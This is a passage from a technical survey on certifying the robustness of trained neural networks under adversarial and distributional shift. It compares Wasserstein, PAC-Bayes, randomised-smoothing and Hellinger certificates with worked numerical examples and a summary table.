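Chu proposes a bound that avoids Rademacher complexity. For each distance t, the method finds the most that the loss can rise when any one training example moves by up to t. It then takes the lowest concave curve that lies above all these values. For p = 1, the worst-case loss at radius r exceeds the average loss by at most the curve's height at r. This holds because each move raises the loss by at most the curve's height at the distance moved, and since the curve is concave, its average height over all moves is at most its height at the average distance.

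In the earlier example of ten correctly classified points, the nearest lie 0.3 from the decision boundary. No point can be misclassified until it has moved at least that far, when the error of the nearest points jumps from 0 to 1. The lowest concave curve above this step rises in a straight line from 0 to 1 over that distance, so at r = 0.1 the certificate is 33 per cent, compared with a true worst-case error of 31 per cent. A Lipschitz certificate gives no finite bound here, because the error jumps at the boundary.

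For deep networks, Chu replaces the exact curve with an "adversarial score", a concave upper bound on that curve. Each layer has its own curve, and feeding the output of one into the next gives a curve for the whole network. Layers that saturate, such as tanh and layer normalisation, have curves that flatten at large distances, so the network's bound can be much tighter than a product of Lipschitz constants.

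To extend the certificate to unseen data, Chu chooses a radius r large enough that the ball around the training data contains the population. The difference between any model's true and training loss is then at most the height of its curve at r. This bound has no covering number and no separate factor for width or number of layers, but the required radius is again of order n^(−1/m).

For the GPT-3 example, with m = 12,288 and a billion examples, Chu calculates this rate as 0.998 and compares it with the 8.13 and 365 above. The comparison is misleading as a vacuity test because 0.998 is only the rate at which the radius shrinks, without its constant. A single example would give a rate of 1, so a billion examples reduce the radius by only 0.2 per cent. Bringing the 8.13 down to 1 would take about 66 times as many examples, but halving the 0.998 would take about 2^12,288 times as many.

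Depth can also affect the score through the weights. For a standard feedforward network, the score is the radius times the product of the layers' norms and the slopes of their activations. If each of 96 layers has a norm of 1.1 and the activations have slope 1, the product is about 9,400. The product stays at 1 only if the developer caps every norm at 1, as spectral normalisation can do.

The trade is more attractive when the data have few dimensions. Chu also trained a network with two layers of 16 tanh units to predict travel times to the centre of Madrid from two coordinates, using 1,000 locations. This network has about 340 parameters, so the capacity term in the vacuity test would be about 12 for a loss between 0 and 1. Counting the travel time, the data have three dimensions, so the factor n^(−1/m) is only 0.1. At a radius of 0.001, the adversarial score was much tighter than the Lipschitz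 certificate. Both were computed for a trained network, but they cover only shifts around the 1,000 training locations, and a certificate for the population would need a much larger radius.

### Randomised networks

The reply that does produce non-vacuous numbers for unseen images changes what the developer certifies. Instead of one fixed set of weights, the network draws its weights at random from a distribution Q each time it makes a prediction. PAC-Bayes theory bounds the average error of such a network by comparing Q with a distribution Π that the developer chose before seeing the training data. In a standard form, with probability at least 1 − δ,

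true error ≤ training error + √((KL(Q, Π) + log(2√n/δ))/(2n))

Here KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, and both errors are averages over random draws of the weights. The bound depends on how much the developer had to change the distribution of the weights to fit the data, and the number of parameters doesn't appear in it.

Suppose Π and Q add independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.05 to every weight, and training moves the centre of the distribution a total distance of 5. The divergence is then 5²/(2 × 0.05²) = 5,000. With 50,000 examples and 99 per cent confidence, the allowance is about 0.22, whether the network has a thousand weights or 11 million.

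The difficulty is keeping the training error low despite the noise. With 11 million weights, noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 per weight typically moves the weight vector by about 166, much farther than training moved its centre. Reducing the noise makes it easier to keep the error low but raises the divergence. Halving the standard deviation to 0.025 would raise the divergence from 5,000 to 20,000 and the allowance to about 0.45.

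Mustafa and colleagues (2024), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Adversarial Risk in Stochastic Neural Networks*, combine PAC-Bayes theory with randomised smoothing, which adds noise to the images. They obtain non-vacuous bounds on the error of convolutional networks under attack, for MNIST and CIFAR-10. The developer can calculate these bounds from the training data alone, and they apply to new images from the same source.

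The adversary in that work can move each input by at most a fixed Euclidean distance, so the bound doesn't automatically hold over a Wasserstein ball of the same radius. The bound also applies only to the randomised network. It doesn't cover a network whose weights the developer fixes at the centre of Q after training, even if that network makes fewer test errors.

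## Certifying a trained network without a capacity term

The earlier bounds need a capacity term because they cover every setting of the weights at once. After training, only one network needs to be certified. If the developer has examples not used in training, the sampling error is that of a single average, whatever the size of the network.

### From the test set to the population

Sinha and colleagues take the first step themselves. Since duality holds for a ball with any centre, they apply it to the empirical distribution P̂_test of a test set. For every γ ≥ 0,

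sup over P with W(P, P̂_test) ≤ ρ of E_P[ℓ(Z)] ≤ γρ + E_P̂_test[φγ(Z)]

This test-set certificate has no statistical term, because it covers only the test examples and whatever an adversary does to them.

Extending it to new data takes one more inequality. Suppose that the loss lies between 0 and B, and that the developer fixed the network and γ before looking at the n test examples. Every surrogate then lies between 0 and B too, because it is never below the ordinary loss and the transport cost is never negative. The n surrogates are independent draws with mean E_P₀[φγ], so Hoeffding's inequality gives, with probability at least 1 − e^(−t),

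E_P₀[φγ(Z)] ≤ E_P̂_test[φγ(Z)] + B√(t/(2n))

Duality around P₀ limits the population worst-case loss to γρ + E_P₀[φγ]. Combining the two inequalities,

sup over P with W(P, P₀) ≤ ρ of E_P[ℓ(Z)] ≤ γρ + E_P̂_test[φγ(Z)] + B√(t/(2n))

With 10,000 test examples, B = 1 and 99.9 per cent confidence, t is about 6.9 and the last term is about 0.019. That term is the same for a network with 25 weights as for a ResNet-18, whose capacity term came to 315. Since ρ appears only in γρ, one run of the adversary certifies every radius at the same confidence.

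Sinha and colleagues left the sampling error out of their published plots. They could have turned the MNIST line into a guarantee for new digits by recomputing it on the 10,000 test images and adding 0.019 times a cap on the loss, if the following conditions held.

### What the guarantee requires

The test examples must be independent draws from the population and must not have influenced the network. A developer who stops training when test accuracy peaks, or picks an architecture by its test score, breaks the second condition. If the developer compares k combinations of network and penalty on the same test set, adding log k to t restores the guarantee. Comparing twenty penalties raises the last term from 0.019 to 0.022, and comparing twenty penalties for each of 1,000 networks raises it to 0.029. Choosing γ on the training data needs no correction.

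The developer also has to cap the cross-entropy loss at B, and can do this by capping the surrogates after the search. The capped loss never exceeds the original loss or B, so its surrogate is at most the smaller of φγ and B. Capping the loss before the search would create a kink and spoil the smoothness that gradient ascent relies on.

The hardest condition to meet is a true upper bound on each surrogate, which gradient ascent doesn't guarantee even if every test example passes the curvature check.

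One way to avoid the search is to verify an upper limit L on how fast the loss can change with the input. *Certified Learning under Distribution Shift* (2026) uses this limit in the Lipschitz certificate for shifts that change only the inputs, and the proof relies on no other fact about the network. For a squared-distance cost, L also gives φγ ≤ ℓ + L²/(4γ), because an adversary who moves a point a distance t gains at most Lt − γt².

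Each image's distance d from the nearest input that the network gets wrong is enough to certify the error rate. As in the ten-point example, the surrogate is 1 − γd, or zero if that is negative. *Adversarial Classification via Distributional Robustness with Wasserstein Ambiguity* (2020) uses duality to turn these surrogates into the worst-case error rate. The exact d is hard to compute, but replacing it with a lower bound can only increase the surrogate, so the certificate stays valid. Existing verification tools provide such bounds one image at a time.

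Suppose a network misclassifies 5 per cent of the test images, and a verifier shows that another 20 per cent are at least 0.5 from an error and the remaining 75 per cent are at least 1 from an error. At γ = 2 only the misclassified images have a positive surrogate, so the certificate at ρ = 0.05 is 0.10 + 0.05, or 15 per cent. The sampling term raises this to about 17 per cent. If the verified distances are exact, an adversary can reach 15 per cent error by moving a tenth of the images a distance of 0.5.

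A cruder bound on the risk is the share of images within a distance R of an error, plus ρ/R, where ρ is the Wasserstein budget. The second term is there because at most a share ρ/R of the probability can move farther than R. A larger R raises the first term and lowers the second. *Risk Analysis and Design Against Adversarial Actions* (2025) builds its bounds from two terms that trade off in this way. In one example, the model is the convex hull of 500 points, and an error is a new point outside it. For a budget of 0.001, the best of 30 values of R gives a bound of 0.21 at 99.9 per cent confidence. The paper also constructs a shift that moves probability from the edge of the hull to just outside it. The risk under that shift is more than half the bound, so the bound is fairly tight.

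Lower bounds on the worst-case loss also show how loose a certificate can be. Chu gives one in which the adversary picks a distance t of at least r for each example and moves a fraction r/t of the example's weight that far. In the ten-point example, moving a third of each nearby point and a tenth of each distant one gives an error rate of 17 per cent. The true worst case is 31 per cent and Chu's upper bound is 33 per cent, so the gap between the two bounds is nearly all due to the looseness of the lower bound.

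### From a loss to an error rate

A certificate for cross-entropy also limits the error rate. The cross-entropy of an example is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct label. If the network misclassifies the example, some other label has at least as much probability, so the correct label has at most one half. The loss is then at least ln 2, or about 0.693. Dividing the loss by ln 2 therefore gives at least 1 for every error and never less than 0 otherwise, so

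worst-case error rate ≤ worst-case cross-entropy / ln 2

This holds for any number of classes, and for a capped loss if the cap is at least ln 2. The best cap is ln 2. Suppose γ is 2, the distance radius is 0.1, and the capped surrogates average 0.08 on 10,000 test images. The certificate is then 0.02 + 0.08 + 0.013 = 0.113, so the error rate is at most about 16 per cent.

The conversion is loose when a network is less than fully confident. A network that classifies every image correctly, but with only 90 per cent confidence, has an average loss of 0.105, which converts to an error bound of 15 per cent even before an adversary perturbs the data.

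### Adding noise to the input

Kumar and colleagues avoid the inner search by changing the classifier. Before each prediction, the program adds random noise to the image, and the network classifies that one noisy copy. The certificate concerns the accuracy of this randomised classifier, averaged over images and noise.

The proof uses the total variation distance between two distributions, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event. Let ψ be an increasing concave function such that the distributions of noisy copies of two images a distance t apart have a total variation distance of at most ψ(t). Let h̄(x, y) be the probability that the classifier gives image x its correct label y. The transport cost is the distance between images, with an infinite cost for changing a label, so ρ and r are equal.

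1. The cheapest coupling pairs each original image x with a shifted image x' that has the same label. The average distance within the pairs is at most ρ.
2. The fall in accuracy is the average of h̄(x, y) − h̄(x', y) over these pairs.
3. A correct prediction is an event, so each difference is at most the total variation distance between the two sets of noisy copies, and therefore at most ψ(‖x − x'‖).
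4. Since ψ is concave, its average over the pairs is at most its value at the average distance, which is at most ψ(ρ).

Accuracy therefore falls by at most ψ(ρ) for any network, however steep or jagged its loss. For Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in every pixel, Kumar and colleagues show that

ψ(ρ) = erf(ρ/(2√2σ))

where erf is the error function. This is the probability that a standard normal variable lies within ρ/(2σ) of zero. At ρ = 0.1 and σ = 0.5 it is 0.08, so accuracy falls by at most 8 points. For small shifts ψ is about 0.4ρ/σ, so doubling the noise halves the loss.

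A better proof could not make this much smaller without using more information about the network. Suppose that every image starts with a 90 per cent chance of a correct prediction and lies near a flat decision boundary. With the same ρ and σ, the adversary can move about a tenth of the images towards the boundary by 0.95. Accuracy on those images drops to 27 per cent, and average accuracy over all images falls by 6.6 percentage points.

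The main drawback is lower accuracy on clean images. Noise with σ = 0.5 moves a CIFAR-10 image a distance of about 28, while the adversary in this example moves it 0.1 on average. The network therefore has to learn to classify very noisy images in order to be certified against a small shift.

To compute the certificate, the program adds noise to test images, counts the correct predictions, and finds a lower confidence limit on the accuracy with the Clopper-Pearson method, an exact interval for a proportion. It then subtracts ψ(ρ) from that limit. With 100,000 samples and 99.9 per cent confidence, this took about 25 seconds per model.

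CIFAR-10 has 60,000 images, so 100,000 samples must include repeats. Treating repeats as independent makes the guarantee for new images slightly too strong. Using each of the 10,000 test images once would lower a certified accuracy of 88 per cent by less than a percentage point.

The guarantee covers a randomised classifier, which may label the same image differently from one run to the next. A developer who prefers a stable answer can take the most frequent label over many noisy copies of the image. When that label is wrong, the correct label has a probability of at most one half, so the randomised classifier errs on that image at least half the time. Taking the most frequent label therefore gives an error rate at most twice the certified error rate.

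### Colour, hue and brightness

Kumar and colleagues also apply noise to the settings of an image transformation rather than to pixels, and measure distance by the change in those settings. The proof still holds if applying the transformation twice has the same effect as applying it once with the two settings added together. They trained a ResNet-110 on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-20 on SVHN, using randomly transformed images.

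Their colour shift multiplies the red, green and blue channels by powers of two and rescales the image so that its brightest value is 1. Doubling only the red channel is a shift of size 1. In one comparison, they drew the exponents at test time from a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 10, so a shift of size 1 lowers accuracy by at most 4 points. For brightness and saturation, they drew both settings uniformly between 0 and 12, so ψ(ρ) = ρ/12. Doubling the average brightness before rescaling then lowers accuracy by at most 8.3 points.

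The result for hue is stronger. If the program rotates every image's hue by an angle drawn uniformly from the full circle, two images that differ only by a hue rotation have identical distributions of noisy copies. ψ is then zero, and the certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 87.9 per cent for a hue rotation of any size. Another version keeps one randomly chosen colour channel, rescales it and deletes the other two, which gives a certified accuracy of 87.1 per cent for any colour shift of the kind described above. In both cases the classifier no longer receives the information that the adversary can change, so it loses only the accuracy that this information would have provided.

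The certificates are non-vacuous. Under small shifts, the certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 was often higher than the measured accuracy of an ordinary network, and the same was true on SVHN.

For adversarial shifts, Kumar and colleagues added Gaussian noise to the pixels and compared the certified accuracy with the accuracy of an undefended network under a strategic attack. The attacker finds the smallest change that fools the network on each image, then attacks only the images where that change is below a threshold, so it uses its budget on vulnerable images instead of resistant ones. The certified accuracy was far higher than the undefended network's accuracy, but undefended networks are easy to outperform in this test because they have almost no resistance to strong attacks.

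The theorem also works in the other direction, from a shifted distribution back to the original. Kumar and colleagues apply it to "unlearnable" datasets, which contain photographs perturbed so that networks trained on them fail on clean ones. If each perturbation has length at most ρ, a randomised classifier's accuracy on clean images is at least its accuracy on held-out perturbed images minus ψ(ρ). A developer who has only the perturbed data can therefore certify the classifier for clean data. The perturbations must be independent across images, so the experiments used a version of the attack with a fixed helper network.

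### Noise combined with Wasserstein training

Gaussian noise can also remove WRM's difficulty with ReLU networks. Yang, Xiang and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Distributional Robustness on Smoothed Classifiers*, average the loss over noise before the adversary searches for a perturbation. They prove that if the loss lies between 0 and B, the gradient of this smoothed loss has Lipschitz constant at most 2B/σ², even when the network has kinks.

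The search depends on the upward curvature, and a direct calculation gives a better constant for it. The curvature in any direction is the average of ℓ(x + noise)·(g² − 1)/σ², where g is the noise in that direction divided by σ. This average is at most 0.48B/σ², reached when the loss is B wherever g² exceeds 1 and zero elsewhere. A penalty coefficient above 0.24B/σ² on squared distance therefore guarantees a single peak for any architecture. The developer can also cap the loss before the search, because noise smooths out kinks.

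Most of the experiments don't meet this condition. At σ = 0.1 and B = 1, the penalty must exceed 24, but the main CIFAR-10 experiments used penalties between 0.25 and 5. Yang and colleagues also trained networks with σ = 0.5 and γ = 1.16, which just meets the condition for a loss capped at 1. The most accurate of these reached 72 per cent on clean images, compared with about 85 per cent at σ = 0.12.

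Their definition of the radius is also a problem because it counts the noise as part of the distance moved. They prove that a smoothed classifier's worst-case loss is never higher than the original classifier's at the same radius. But the noise takes up part of that radius, so the result doesn't show that noise helps against an equally strong adversary. Noise with σ = 0.1 moves a CIFAR-10 image a squared distance of about 31. The largest radius they report for that dataset is 1.53, or 2.3 in squared distance. A ball that small would contain practically no noisy distributions, so the reported radii appear to leave the noise out.

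Treating the smoothed loss as an ordinary loss avoids this problem. The ball then limits only how far the adversary moves the images before the noise is added, and the duality theorem and the Hoeffding extension apply unchanged. The search is also the same, since noise adds only a constant to the squared distance. But the program has to estimate the smoothed loss from samples, so each surrogate needs its own margin for error.

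The new method's measured advantage may be overstated. Under a gradient attack with a displacement of 0.92 on CIFAR-10, it kept 66.9 per cent accuracy, compared with 50.4 per cent for TRADES and 0.9 per cent for projected-gradient training. The last figure is implausibly low for a network trained against such attacks, which suggests a badly tuned baseline. The network trained and tested at a displacement of 1.53 was also more accurate under attack (76.2 per cent) than the one at 0.92, possibly because noise made the gradients too unreliable for the attack to work well.

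Certified accuracy is better evidence, because it doesn't depend on the quality of an attack. Yang and colleagues computed it with the standard smoothing method, which finds a radius within which the majority vote on an image cannot change. On CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, a dataset of small photographs, their method did about as well as simpler training on noisy images, or slightly worse. But it was more accurate than WRM under attack at every penalty they tried. The noise also let them keep ReLUs, which gave 65 per cent accuracy at a displacement of 1, compared with 55 per cent for ELUs.

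### A certificate for reweighted data

Weber, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Certifying Out-of-Domain Generalization for Blackbox Functions*, replace the Wasserstein distance with the Hellinger distance. For distributions P and Q that give probabilities p(z) and q(z) to each example,

H(P, Q) = √(1 − Σ √(p(z)q(z)))

with an integral in place of the sum for continuous data. The distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no examples in common.

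Their bound needs only the mean and variance of the loss, so the network can be a black box. For the error rate it has a short geometric proof. The square roots of a distribution's probabilities form a vector of length 1, and two distributions at Hellinger distance h have vectors separated by an angle α with cos α = 1 − h². If the network's error rate under P is e, the part of P's vector that belongs to misclassified examples has length √e. The vector therefore makes an angle β with the space of correctly classified examples, where sin β = √e. Turning it by at most α can increase that angle to at most α + β, so

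worst-case error rate ≤ sin²(α + β)

as long as α + β is at most 90 degrees. Beyond that, the bound is 1.

Suppose a classifier has an error rate of 5 per cent on ten equally common classes, and one class then doubles in frequency. The Hellinger distance between the old and new distributions is 0.10, and the bound on the new error rate is 12.9 per cent. If all the errors were in that class, the true error rate would rise to 10 per cent. The bound is higher because it also covers every other shift of the same size.

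To account for a finite test set, Weber and colleagues use Hoeffding's inequality for the mean and a similar inequality for the variance. At 99 per cent confidence, they certified EfficientNet-B7 on ImageNet and BERT, a language model, on Yelp reviews. They describe the ImageNet result as the first non-vacuous certificate of its kind at that scale. They also tested 100,000 random changes in class frequencies on CIFAR-10 and Yelp, and the measured errors stayed within the certified limits.

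The certificate is weak when inputs change, as with Kullback-Leibler balls. If a new camera alters every photograph slightly, the Hellinger distance can be 1, and the certificate then guarantees nothing. It can still be useful when the shift affects only some of the images. Weber and colleagues test this on coloured MNIST digits, where the colour predicts the label in training and the opposite label at test time. If 10 per cent of the digits have swapped colours, the distance is 0.23. For a network that makes no errors on the original digits, the bound on the error rate is then exactly 10 per cent, the rate it would have if it misclassified every swapped digit.

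Even when the distributions overlap, the developer may not know how far apart they are. Weber and colleagues acknowledge that estimating the Hellinger distance from realistic data is still largely an open problem.

They also compared their Hellinger certificate with the Wasserstein certificate of Sinha and colleagues on synthetic data from a mixture of Gaussians, where the shift moved every point by the same vector. The Wasserstein certificate quickly became vacuous as the shift grew, and it loosened as they made the network wider or deeper. The Hellinger certificate barely depended on the architecture. But to convert the length of the vector into a Hellinger distance, they needed the formula for the data distribution, which nobody has for photographs.

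Adding Gaussian noise to the inputs makes the original and shifted distributions overlap. If two images are a distance t apart, the squared Hellinger distance between their noisy versions is 1 − exp(−t²/(8σ²)), which is at most t²/(8σ²). Squared Hellinger distance is convex, so averaging over a transport plan with root-mean-square distance r shows that the Hellinger distance between the noisy datasets is at most r/(σ√8). At r = 0.1 and σ = 0.5, that is about 0.07. If the randomised classifier has an error rate of 5 per cent, its worst-case error rate is then at most about 10 per cent, compared with 13 per cent from the total variation bound. The total variation bound also covers the stronger adversary with p = 1, so the comparison is not quite equal.

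The table compares the certificates for one network that has already been trained.

| Certificate | What it assumes | What it covers | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test-set certificate of Sinha and colleagues, with the Hoeffding term | Capped loss, fresh test data and a true upper bound on each surrogate | Average loss within a Wasserstein ball, for any transport cost | A search around each test image, plus about 0.019 for 10,000 images and B = 1 |
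| Verified distances, as in *Adversarial Classification via Distributional Robustness with Wasserstein Ambiguity* | A lower limit on each image's distance from an error | Error rate within a Wasserstein ball | Verification of every test image |
| Verified slope, as in *Certified Learning under Distribution Shift* | A valid Lipschitz constant for the loss | Average loss when only the inputs shift | Verification of the network, and a loose bound if the constant is large |
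| Input noise, Kumar and colleagues | A fresh random change to each input before prediction | Accuracy when pixels, colour, hue or brightness shift by a limited average amount | About 25 seconds, and lower accuracy on clean images |
| Noise with a penalty, adapted from Yang and colleagues | Capped loss, Gaussian noise and γ above 0.24B/σ² | Average smoothed loss within a squared-distance ball, including for ReLU networks | A search with many noise samples per image |
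| Hellinger certificate, Weber and colleagues | Bounded loss | Reweighted data and a limited share of new inputs | One pass through the test set, but no guarantee if every input changes |
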